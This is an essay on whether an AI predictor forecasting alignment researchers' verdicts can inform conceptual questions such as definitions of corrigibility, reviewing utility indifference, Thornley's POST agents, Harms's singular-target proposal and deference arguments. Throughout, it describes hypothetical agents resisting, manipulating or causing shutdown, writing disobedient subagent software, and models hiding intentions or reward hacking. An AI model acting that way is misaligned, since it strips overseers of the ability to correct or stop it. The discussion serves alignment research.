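# Forecasting what alignment researchers would conclude as an answer to conceptual alignment questions

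## What is a conceptual alignment question, and why ask a predictor about it?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than the people overseeing them. Researchers settle some alignment questions by experiment, such as by giving a model an opportunity to cheat on a test and counting how often it cheats, and others by mathematical proof. Neither method settles questions such as whether a proposed definition of corrigibility is a good one. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its overseers, and researchers have argued for years over how to define it.

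One proposal is to ask a trustworthy AI system to forecast what alignment researchers would conclude about such questions. The forecast is a claim about the researchers, and anyone can check it against what they later say. It is much less obvious whether we can also learn something about corrigibility from it.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question "conceptual", roughly, when nobody has realistic access to the true answer and there is no widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments.

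A conceptual question is one that we have no agreed way to settle, such as whether humans have free will or whether some AI model is conscious. These questions may have correct answers, but nobody knows how to find them. A question can be hard without being conceptual. The Riemann hypothesis has been open since 1859, but mathematicians agree that a proof would settle it. Finding out whether a chemical causes cancer may take decades of study, but the methods are not in dispute.

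The second property excludes questions on which argument makes no progress. Cooper and colleagues illustrate it with utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob replies that it fails when the amounts of good are infinite. If Alice had limited her claim to finite cases, Bob's reply is nearly irrelevant, and people who disagree about utilitarianism can agree about that. The general thesis is that people disagree less when rating arguments than when rating conclusions, and that rating arguments helps them reach conclusions. The evidence is informal. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important.

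### Three readings of "adequate"

Many subjects include both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. In voting theory, whether a set of axioms is mutually inconsistent is settled by proof. Cooper and colleagues contrast this question with ones they count as conceptual, such as "Does formalization X faithfully represent intuitive concept Y?" and "What properties should a voting rule have?" The question of whether a definition of corrigibility is adequate also combines conceptual and non-conceptual questions.

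Under a toy definition, a system is corrigible if it shuts down whenever its overseers press a stop button and never gains anything by preventing them from pressing it. On a formal reading, "adequate" means that the definition meets some listed conditions, such as that at least one possible system satisfies both clauses. Given a mathematical model of the system, someone can prove or refute that this condition holds.

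On a conceptual reading, "adequate" means that the definition captures the informal idea people had in mind. Here X is the definition and Y is corrigibility, and people debate the question by considering cases. For example, a system could satisfy both clauses but have talked its overseers, out of habit, into never wanting to press the button. Most people would hesitate to call that system corrigible. A defender might add a clause against manipulation, and a critic might answer that "manipulation" now needs a definition at least as much as "corrigibility" did. By this point both have learned something without running an experiment or proving a theorem.

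"Adequate" can also be read normatively, to mean that the definition picks out the property we ought to want. Someone could agree that the toy definition captures corrigibility perfectly and still object to building systems that meet it, because those systems would defer to whoever held the button. Answers to the normative question depend on values as well as understanding.

A survey that asked researchers only "Is this definition adequate?" would combine these separate issues into one answer. One respondent might vote no because a theorem is missing, a second because of the manipulation case, and a third because she thinks obedience is the wrong goal, but the tally would show only three no votes.

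### Why people want help with these questions, and why it is hard to trust

People are interested in handing conceptual questions to AI systems because labour is short. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that making very powerful AI safe may take a great deal of work in a short time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. AI systems could do much of that work if people could get them to do it well. Carlsmith worries about evaluation. When developers can tell good output from bad, they can train on that judgment directly, or at least keep adjusting the system until the output improves. When they can't, they may get work that plays to their biases (sycophancy), work that games the test (reward hacking), or work they have no idea how to judge.

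Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" domains, they check whether a metric improved, such as how well a language model predicts internet text. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they make fuzzier judgments about whether an experiment was worth running or whether a hypothesis fits the data. But experiments can expose bad ideas, and mathematicians have reliable ways of checking each other's proofs. "Conceptual research" has no such experiments or reliable checks. People think and argue about a claim until they reach a view, but get no further evidence about whether they were right. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, where he thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement than in the sciences.

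Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how it can be checked, not on the skill it took to produce. Einstein's work on relativity was a major conceptual achievement, but it doesn't count as conceptual research here because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. The timing of the check also matters, since a forecast about the next fifty years can't be fully checked until long after people needed to rely on it.

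By this standard, a lot of alignment research is normal science. Carlsmith cites, for example, an experiment that tested whether training a model against visible bad intentions in its written reasoning stops it from cheating, and found that the training only hid the intentions. He counts formalizing alignment-relevant concepts as conceptual research, which clearly includes defining corrigibility. The stakes also differ from those of ordinary engineering. Developers who lose time and money on a failed training run can try again, but a mistake in the argument that a powerful system is safe might leave no second chance.

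He is fairly cautious about how much follows. Philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work, even when they disagree about the answers. AI models already struck him as better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and people can give feedback on conceptual work without waiting for lab experiments. He also expects AI systems that do empirical alignment research to help improve the methods for checking conceptual research.

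Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They call a task "fuzzy" when it lacks clear evaluation criteria, and they point out that some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed. This goes beyond Carlsmith's concern about a weak signal, because adding reviewers reduces noise but does little to correct an error they share. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed must carry light. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can wait for such corrections.

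Some readers of Carlsmith's essay objected to his scheme in the comments, arguing that ordinary science also rests on conceptual judgment. One commenter had wanted to know how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after release, and found some sources giving about one millisecond and others about ten. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The commenter believed the shorter figure measured how quickly the substance cleared from the gap between cells, on the mistaken assumption that it cleared mainly by reabsorption. Spotting that error takes a conceptual thought ("this is not measuring what they think it is"), which more data would not automatically supply. If science does depend on such judgment, an AI system that learns only from experimental feedback might be bad at science in general.

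Carlsmith replied that he agreed about the thinking, but that his category concerned the checking. Once someone suggests that the one-millisecond figure measures the wrong thing, biologists can test that. The commenter was not satisfied, and I think the commenter was right as far as definitions go, because it is usually possible to check a claim that a model is missing something, but much harder to check a claim that it is missing nothing.

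That asymmetry applies to corrigibility. If someone describes a system that meets a proposed definition of corrigibility but manipulates its overseers, a reader can examine the counterexample and accept it. Calling the definition adequate amounts to claiming that no such counterexample exists, which nobody can establish by searching for one.

### A predictor that keeps claims apart from facts

If developers train an AI system to produce answers that human judges like, its answers to conceptual questions will tend to reflect what the judges like. The Scientist AI is a design that tries to avoid this. It comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal, and at its centre is a predictor: an AI system that outputs probabilities for statements and that nobody trains to bring about any outcome. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety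 from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the formal version. The predictor Q receives a statement y and a context x, and its target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad prior P₀ and updating on a fixed dataset Dₙ:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Training never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. The hope is that it will therefore not try to influence events through its predictions.

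For conceptual questions, the most important part of the design is how it treats the training data. People write false things, and they write to persuade. A model trained on raw text absorbs the claims and the persuasion together. LawZero therefore wants to rewrite the data before training. Each record becomes either a factual observation (a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement) or a communication act, which records that someone said something, along with the source, venue and date. Most text is treated as a communication act by default. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, give the example that it is false that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. If someone flooded the internet with pages asserting that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model might start repeating the claim, while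 a predictor trained on rewritten data would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

When the data record that an author wrote a claim X, the design requires "X is true" to be one of the possible explanations for this, alongside others such as an intention to mislead. So the predictor still has to assign a probability to X itself, even in fields where nobody has ever observed X directly.

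Much of this is still a plan. Bengio and colleagues state what the rewriting step must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it, and their accuracy results hold in the limit of ample data and computation.

### The direct question and the verdict forecast

A user can ask the predictor two different questions about a definition D. The direct question is how likely a claim is to be true, here the claim that D captures the informal idea of corrigibility. The other question calls for a verdict forecast, which is the probability that a named group of researchers, called the panel, would endorse the claim. A usable verdict forecast might give the probability that at least seven of ten named researchers, when asked next March whether D captures the informal idea of corrigibility, will answer yes.

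The probability that a claim is true can differ greatly from the probability that a panel of experts would endorse it, and both can be correct. For example, a predictor should assign a probability near zero to the claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but near one to the claim that a panel of European astronomers in the year 1400 would have endorsed it.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) made the separation so that a user could ask directly for the system's own estimate "rather than what a human would say in this context". With a verdict forecast, the user asks for what a human would say. The direct question has two weaknesses when the subject is conceptual, and these are the reasons for taking what looks like a step backwards.

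One weakness is that the claim may not be the kind of thing that has a probability of being true. The predictor works on statements that assert some determinate property of the world. "Red is the best color" asserts no such property, so the rewriting step would turn it into a statement that a certain person said it. Bengio and colleagues say that their accuracy argument covers only determinate claims, and that their system is not guaranteed to reach the truth on contested moral claims. The formal reading of "adequate" makes the claim determinate, but the normative reading may well not. The conceptual reading is hard to classify because people disagree about whether there is a fact about what an informal idea includes.

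The other weakness is that nobody can check the answer. Suppose the predictor gives D a probability of 0.35. To decide whether to trust its probabilities, we would test its calibration, which is how well they match observed frequencies. If it is well calibrated, about 35 in 100 of the claims it gives 0.35 should turn out true. But we never observe whether a conceptual claim turns out true, so we can't calculate that frequency.

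A verdict forecast has neither problem. People who disagree about the status of "torture is wrong" still agree that a given person either said it or did not. The predictor's designers class people's beliefs as unobservable and their utterances as observable, which is a good reason to forecast recorded answers rather than inner convictions. Once the panel has answered, anyone can score the forecast. A common method, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, so a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the panel endorses the definition and 0.64 if it does not. A few hundred such questions are enough to clearly distinguish a good forecaster from a poor one. Developers can also test the predictor without a new survey by holding back verdicts that researchers have already given and checking whether it predicts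 them. Carlsmith suggests the same method for testing AI systems on futurism.

In Carlsmith's terms, switching from the question itself to a forecast of researchers' conclusions replaces conceptual research with a number that can go up. That is most of the switch's appeal and also its risk, because the number rises as the predictor gets better at matching researchers, whether or not they are right. Bowkis and colleagues warn that human approval on hard-to-supervise tasks does not indicate correctness. A perfect forecaster of physicists' views in 1880 would have reported strong support for the aether.

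Expert verdicts also vary, both between experts and over time. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, compared language models with experts on subjective evaluations of proposals. They found that the experts differed widely from one another, relied on criteria they could not fully put into words, and changed their judgments over time. A forecast therefore needs a specified panel, wording and date to have a definite target. The models had more trouble matching judgments that depended on values, which suggests that the normative reading of "adequate" may be the hardest to forecast. Alignment researchers also have the least claim to be the right panel for that reading. When asked who should define right and wrong for AI systems, Bengio answered that it should be a social choice.

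For a future public version of the Scientist AI, Fornasiere and colleagues propose that users be able to ask only factual questions, not questions about how agents would behave, so that nobody can extract a dangerous recipe by asking what an expert chemist would do. This rule would also block requests for forecasts of researchers' verdicts, since those ask how agents would behave. Researchers who wanted such forecasts would need some other form of access.

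## How have researchers judged proposed definitions of corrigibility?

Researchers have judged definitions of corrigibility since 2015 in papers, forum threads and public debates. These judgments come from a few people who chose to write, not from a survey. Readers who find nothing wrong with a definition seldom say so, which probably makes the record more negative than a panel's answers would be. It still shows what sort of judgment a predictor would have to forecast.

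### The 2015 conditions and utility indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list conditions that an agent must meet to count as corrigible. Three of the four worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. At a minimum, they say, a corrigible agent:

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
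- does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new systems or modifies itself.

Soares and colleagues model the agent as having a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and choosing the action with the highest expected number. Almost any such agent scores higher if it keeps running, so it has an incentive to stop people from turning it off. Adding a penalty for deception doesn't remove the incentive. The agent would still gain by finding a way to mislead its programmers that doesn't count as "deception" under the penalty's definition. Soares and colleagues think nobody should build a system that searches for such a loophole, even if its builders expect the search to fail.

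To make the problem small enough to treat mathematically, they considered a single shutdown button. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, and it must neither prevent nor cause a press. It may build other agents only if they obey the button too. Apart from these requirements, it should pursue its normal goal.

Let N be the possibly mistaken utility function for that normal goal, and let S be a function that rewards shutting down safely. The agent takes an action a₁, observes o, which shows whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes a final action a₂. The obvious design uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does.

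Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility from normal operation and 5 from shutting down, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. Its expected utility is 7.5. If it can spend 1 unit to make sure that nobody presses the button, its expected utility rises to 9, so it will prevent the press. If shutting down is worth 20 units instead, the agent gains from a press. An agent that couldn't reach the button might then do something harmful so that its programmers would press it.

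Utility indifference, a technique that Armstrong had introduced, adds a correction f to cancel both incentives:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

U(a₁, o, a₂) = S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody presses it

f(a₁) = E[N | no press; a₁] − E[S | press; a₁]

E stands for expected value. The correction makes up for whatever the agent would lose from a press and takes away whatever it would gain. In the example, the agent now expects 10 with or without a press, so spending 1 unit to prevent one would leave it with 9.

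Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when it observes a press of the shutdown button, and that beforehand it will not accept any loss in normal operation to change the probability of a press. They concluded that the agent still does not meet the requirements against preventing and causing a press, although these results seem to show that it does. They also found that it fails the requirement about building other agents.

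In that failure, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose software that obeys the shutdown button gives 99 units in normal operation and 0 after a press. Software that ignores the button gives 100 in normal operation, because it is slightly easier to write, and −1000 after a press. The correction f is 99 for the obedient software and 1100 for the disobedient software, so after a press the agent gets 99 with the obedient software and 100 with the disobedient software. It therefore writes the disobedient software to gain one unit. No penalty in S can change this, because f always cancels it.

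The other counterexample uses a coin toss. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. The proof had covered manipulation that lowers the expected utility given no press, but the arm raises it by changing which cases are averaged. In a richer setting, an agent might commit itself to destructive acts after any disappointing outcome so that people would shut it down.

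Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder to them, since the purpose of the method is to compensate the agent. Armstrong's own version avoids the machinery problem, but its agents act as if they held false beliefs and so take bad gambles. Soares and colleagues concluded that no solution yet existed.

They were also unsure about their own requirements. An agent that must preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down, and they could not say how much checking would be reasonable. The instruction to "shut down" is also unclear for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping the cranes at once could endanger people nearby.

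### Disputes over the list itself

Later writers disagree about whether a corrigible agent must avoid causing its own shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building systems whose goal is to be shut down. Such a system would press its own off-button if it had access to it, and if it became capable of escaping human control, it would shut down rather than harm anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that agents like this would manipulate people into turning them off, but Goldstein and Robinson reply that the problem is not so serious.

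Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the assumption that it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. He also replaces the shutdown button with any request to shut down and lets the required behaviour depend on the circumstances. By contrast, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the older requirement that an agent neither block its shutdown mechanism nor force its activation.

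Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, has the opposite complaint about the list. He thinks corrigibility should be treated as a whole, not worked on one condition at a time. In 2026 he commented on a colleague's "corrigibility transformation", a method for converting an agent that resists correction into one that accepts it. Harms read the mathematics as describing a system that works out what the original agent would do and then does that with one change. He doubted that such a system would describe itself as corrigible if asked. He granted that progress on individual conditions is meaningful, but wanted a clear distinction between the narrow property that the transformation produces and corrigibility in the full sense.

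### Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley deliberately aims for less than the 2015 list. He addresses only shutdownability, leaving out the repair of safety measures and submission to modification. He calls each possible "life" of an agent, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. Suppose an agent has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one. Given some innocent-looking conditions, making the long one slightly better is enough to create a preference for it, and the agent may then resist shutdown. Making the short one slightly better may lead it to seek shutdown.

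One of those conditions is that the agent's preferences are complete. Roughly, this means that if the agent lacks a preference between two options, slightly improving one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley drops this condition. Under his definition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but lacks a preference between every pair of different lengths. He defines preference purely by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

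Thornley defends this pattern, which may look incoherent, with an example about ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Together with some other conditions, POST implies that an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. The agent acts much like a person who is certain that they can't affect when they will die. Thornley argues that this keeps the agent shutdownable even if, among trajectories of the same length, it prefers those with more paperclips, the standard example of a badly misaligned goal.

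One objection is that agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to money pumps, series of trades that leave them paying for something they could have had for free, so they might complete their preferences to protect themselves. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call that irrational, but he replies that an engineer only needs it to be possible.

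John Wentworth, in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, raised a different worry, that an agent could manipulate the shutdown button without changing the overall chance of a press. Suppose an agent prefers A2 to A1, two outcomes in which nobody presses the button, and has no preference between either of them and B, in which somebody does. The agent can commit itself to causing a press in some cases that would have ended in A1, and to preventing one equally often in cases that would have ended in B, steering those to A2. It then gets A2 more often. But people wanted to decide for themselves when to press the button, and the presses the agent causes do not make up for the ones it prevents.

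Sami Petersen's work named this effect "trammelling". In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen argues that Wentworth and David Lorell were wrong to claim that incomplete preferences make agents play strictly dominated strategies (ones that some alternative beats). Wentworth remained unsure whether this solved the shutdown problem, because the preferences in an agent's decision rule may differ from those its behaviour reveals, and the revealed ones matter for shutdown. After a first exchange with Thornley, he wrote that he was "reasonably optimistic" about overcoming the problems, but that changing the decision rule would not automatically be enough.

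Thornley then gave a longer answer based on a further principle, that an agent should never choose an option that does worse than another no matter when shutdown happens. Suppose that leaving the button alone gives the agent 1 unit at the first step and, if it survives, 2 more at the second. Blocking the button gives 0 and then 2, but makes the agent more likely to survive. Leaving the button alone gives more whether shutdown comes after one step (1 against 0) or two (3 against 2), so the agent already prefers it. Thornley argues that trammelling can create a preference where there was none but cannot reverse an existing one. The argument assumes that the agent always loses something by resisting shutdown, so it would not cover a way of resisting that involves no loss.

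A commenter in the same discussion was no longer sure that the shutdown problem made sense. The commenter imagined an AI, built to make money for its owner, that persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The AI might be earning money legitimately, or it might be bribing its owner not to press the shutdown button. Another participant suggested looking inside the system to see whether it had considered the effect on the button. The commenter replied that judging the purity of someone's intentions is hard enough with humans. Thornley had a related reason for choosing POST. Whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on human preferences, since manipulating a user into keeping the agent running counts but satisfying the user does not. He therefore looked for a condition that doesn't mention resistance.

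Thorstad objects that training agents to be neutral about how long a game lasts makes them less useful. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds three more. A neutral agent randomizes between the short game and the long one, even though the long one often has more coins. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, a neutral agent would average about 50, while an ordinary agent would learn to collect 100. Thorstad calls this loss a high safety tax. He notes that the researchers who trained such agents, including Thornley, know that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary idea of it. He also thinks the case for accepting the loss is weak, because the main arguments that AI systems will resist shutdown in catastrophic situations need further assumptions and evidence.

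### Harms's singular target, and the flaw in its formula

Harms's alternative is to make corrigibility an AI's only top-level goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a system whose overriding objective is to empower designated people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. In an interview recorded in October 2025 and published by Robert Wiblin, Harms argued that developers should strip out competing goals because any other goal gives an AI reasons to resist shutdown.

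After Harms first set out his proposal in 2024, some readers found the definition too loose. One had expected Harms to state directly the properties he meant, and felt the definition was closer to "we'll know it when we see it". Harms pointed to the short definition he had opened with, in which a corrigible agent treats itself as a flawed tool and focuses on helping its principal fix those flaws, and to the formal treatment he was about to publish. Another reader thought he had turned corrigibility into an engineering problem, and a third, after skimming the work, was not persuaded.

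In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms defended corrigibility as an AI's singular target, calling it the most plausible way to build superintelligent AI without losing control of it. The researcher Jeremy Gillen accepted Harms's terms for the debate but doubted that attempting this would lead to better behaviour on a sufficiently early try. Neither could cite results, since essentially no empirical work had followed, according to Harms in the October interview.

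The formal treatment fared worse than the informal one, and Harms himself withdrew it in 2025. He had proposed that an AI should maximize a measure of its principal's power. If the AI controls how the world turns out and people's actions reveal their values, the measure simplifies to:

power = E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ]

v and v′ are two sets of values drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and f is the AI's policy. The policy takes what the person really values and what the person's action expresses, in that order, and produces an outcome. Both terms measure how good that outcome is according to v. In the first term the person's action expresses v, and in the second, the baseline, it expresses v′. The difference was meant to measure how much people gain by asking for what they want. An AI that ignored its principal would score zero.

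Suppose an outcome is worth 1 by the values it serves and 0 by any others, and a ruined universe is worth −10 by anyone's values. Ignoring the rare draws in which v and v′ coincide, an AI that always does what the person's action expresses scores 1 − 0 = 1. A second AI obeys when the person's action and real values differ, and ruins the universe when they match. The action and values differ in the formula's first term, so this AI obeys and gets 1. They match by construction in the baseline, so it gets −10 there. The formula subtracts the baseline, which gives the second AI a score of 1 − (−10) = 11. Real people's actions usually match their values, so an AI that maximized this measure would ruin the universe in almost every real case.

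Harms found the flaw while working on a toy problem that another researcher had asked him to try. No researcher who had read his work seems to have noticed it, though he added that not many had checked the mathematics. He considered deleting the subtracted term, but an AI might then gather power for itself whenever its principal's wishes were ambiguous. He also considered a more elaborate fix that kept the minus sign, but it still did not seem to him to capture what power means. He concluded that he should keep the formula only as a warning, and he added notices to his original posts.

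He still thought corrigibility as a single target was basically right, because developers who narrowly missed it might have a better chance of recovering than developers who narrowly missed human values. But conversations with Gillen and Wentworth had made him more pessimistic about reaching it. He had pictured developers starting near corrigibility and improving the system step by step. He now thought a small improvement in behaviour might require a very different system, and that without a good theory of how minds work, developers might stop seeing signs of problems before the problems were fixed.

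### The record

| Definition or proposal | Judges | Verdict | Main reason | Did the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on an agent causing its own shutdown | Soares and colleagues; Goldstein and Robinson; Thorstad | Split | Danger of manipulation against the benefits of an agent that welcomes shutdown | No recorded change |
| Utility indifference | Soares and colleagues | Unsatisfactory | Disobedient machinery; the coin and the arm | No |
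| POST and incomplete preferences | Wentworth | Worried, then reasonably optimistic | Trammelling might complete the preferences | Softened, but not settled |
| POST | Thorstad | Too costly | Neutral agents pass up longer, more useful runs | No recorded change |
| The "corrigibility transformation" | Harms | Meaningful but narrow | One property is not the whole of corrigibility | No recorded change |
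| Corrigibility as a singular target | Harms; Gillen | Harms in favour, Gillen sceptical | Whether an early attempt would help | Harms kept his view with less confidence |
| Harms's formula for power | Harms | Proposed, then discarded | It rewards ruining the universe | Yes, reversed |

### What a forecaster would have to predict

The 2015 formula would be the easy case to forecast, because Soares and colleagues published two counterexamples that any reader can check. A panel asked whether the formula meets the requirements Soares and colleagues set would very probably say no.

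The ban on causing shutdown is harder to forecast because the forecaster needs to know how large the minority is. If each of ten researchers independently has a 60% chance of endorsing the ban, the chance that at least seven endorse it is about 38%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 88%. A modest error about individual opinion therefore causes a large error about the panel's verdict, and replacing two or three panel members could change that verdict.

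With POST, the forecaster would have to guess what respondents took "adequate" to mean. Thornley would presumably say that POST is not an adequate definition of corrigibility in the 2015 sense, since he set aside most of that list, but that it is adequate for keeping agents shutdownable. Thorstad instead asks whether the property is worth having given its drawbacks, which is close to the normative reading of "adequate". Even if the question specified a meaning, the commenter with the stipend example might refuse to answer.

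Reversals like Harms's are hard to forecast for a different reason. The counterexample follows from the formula he published and takes only a few lines of arithmetic to check, but a forecaster would have had to predict whether anyone would find it before the survey date. Someone who in 2024 gave a probability of 0.9 that Harms would still stand by his formula at the end of 2025 would have received a Brier score of 0.81, where the worst possible score is 1. There were reasons to be less confident, since Harms had warned readers not to trust his mathematics and every formula that Soares and colleagues tried had failed. The question would also have needed to be precise, because by the end of 2025 Harms had rejected his formula but still endorsed his target.

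## What does a forecast of the researchers' verdict say about the question itself?

A forecast that Harms would stand by his formula was a claim about Harms. To learn anything about the formula from it, someone would also need to know how often Harms is right about his own formulas. The same is true of a panel of researchers, and elementary probability shows how much evidence their verdict, or a forecast of it, gives about the question.

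Let A be the claim that a definition D is adequate, on one fixed reading of "adequate", and let V be the event that the panel endorses D. A user who receives the forecast P(V) can turn it into a probability for A:

P(A) = P(A | V) P(V) + P(A | not V) P(not V)

P(A | V) is the probability that D is adequate given that the panel endorses it, and P(A | not V) is the same probability given that the panel doesn't. The forecast gives only P(V). The two conditional probabilities depend on how well the panel judges definitions, and the user has to get them elsewhere.

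### A worked example

Suppose the user gives D a 0.2 chance of being adequate before hearing from the predictor, and believes that the panel endorses 80% of adequate definitions and 30% of inadequate ones. Out of 100 definitions like D, the panel endorses 16 of the 20 adequate ones and 24 of the 80 inadequate ones. So 16 of the 40 it endorses are adequate, and P(A | V) is 0.40. Of the 60 it turns down, 4 are adequate, so P(A | not V) is about 0.07.

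| Forecast that the panel endorses D | Probability that D is adequate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.07 |

Even if the panel were certain to endorse D, D would more likely be inadequate than adequate, because inadequate definitions are much more common. A forecast of 0.7 puts the probability that D is adequate at 0.40 × 0.7 + 0.07 × 0.3, or about 0.30. A user who read that forecast as "70% likely to be adequate" would overestimate the probability by more than a factor of two. A forecast of 0.4 leaves the user's estimate unchanged, because the user already expected the panel to endorse 40% of such definitions. Any lower forecast reduces the estimate.

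No forecast can move the user's probability outside the range from 0.07 to 0.40. A better predictor would give forecasts closer to 0 or 1, but only a better panel would widen the range.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation keeps P(A | V) and P(A | not V) fixed while P(V) changes. It therefore assumes that someone who already knew the verdict would learn nothing more about A from the forecast.

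This fails if the predictor expects an endorsement for reasons mostly unrelated to D's merits. Suppose the forecast is 0.7 because several panel members helped write D. Panels judging their own members' work might endorse 80% of adequate definitions and 70% of inadequate ones. A user who knew this would expect an endorsement 72% of the time, so a forecast of 0.7 would leave P(A) at about 0.20. A user who didn't know would calculate 0.30 from the same forecast.

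The 80% and 30% are also hard to estimate. If "adequate" is read formally, someone could count how many old verdicts held up against later proofs or counterexamples. If it is read conceptually, accepted counterexamples show that some definitions were inadequate, so someone could count how often researchers had endorsed those. But nobody has a list of definitions known to be adequate, so nobody can count how many of those the panel would endorse. Users can use the rates from formal cases, but they would be guessing that researchers judge both kinds of question about equally well.

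### When the forecast adds nothing

The predictor's own probability for A is its answer to the direct question. In the extreme case, that probability follows the panel's opinion. Philosophers call this expert deference.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) introduces deference with the example of a local weather forecaster. Someone who defers to her completely has a 60% credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) in rain, given that hers is 60%. The same holds for any other number and any other claim about the weather. An adviser whom someone treats this way is an "expert" in a sense that goes back to the philosopher Haim Gaifman's 1988 work.

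In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, the principle that people should treat their own future selves as experts. As Briggs roughly puts it in *Distorted Reflection*, your credence in a claim should equal the credence you expect to have in it later. If you are sure that tomorrow's evidence will leave you 90% confident, you should be 90% confident today.

The same reasoning applies to a predictor and a panel. Let x be the panel's credence in A after it has studied D. A predictor that defers completely has P(A | panel's credence is x) = x for every x. Averaging over the possible values of x gives:

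P(A) = the sum of x · P(panel's credence is x) = the expected value of x

For example, the predictor might give a 50% chance that the panel finds a serious problem with D and ends up with a credence of 0.1, and a 50% chance that it finds nothing and ends up with a credence of 0.5. The expected credence is 0.3, so the predictor's answer to the direct question must also be 0.3, and a user who has one of these numbers learns nothing from the other.

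This result is about the panel's credence, but a verdict is a yes or a no. Suppose the panel agrees on a single credence and endorses D exactly when that credence is above 0.5. If a predictor who defers completely is sure that the panel will settle on 0.6, the verdict forecast is 1 while the direct answer is 0.6. If the verdict forecast is 0.8, the panel's expected credence must be at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Complete deference therefore allows any direct answer between 0.40 and 0.90, and an answer outside that range means that the predictor does not fully defer to the panel.

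You can defer to an expert on each claim separately without deferring to her opinions as a whole. Suppose exactly one of three definitions is adequate, and all three are equally likely. The expert always puts half of her credence on the right definition and half on the next one in the list, going back to the start after the third. If you hear only that she gives the first definition 0.5, then either the first or the third is right, so you should also give the first 0.5. But if you hear that she splits her credence between the first and the second, you can be certain that the first is right, although she gives it only 0.5. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, calls these norms local and global deference, and credits Gaifman with showing that they are not equivalent. Gallow's theorems show that, in a good sense, Gaifman's example is the only case where they differ, so the distinction probably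 won't matter for most forecasts of a panel.

### Reasons not to defer

Critics of the reflection principle asked why people should trust a future self who will be thinking badly. Van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would disturb his judgment. Ulysses should not adopt in advance the opinions he expects to have while hearing it. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads van Fraassen's principle as covering learning and other favourable changes of opinion. Forgetting and other unfavourable changes need a separate principle.

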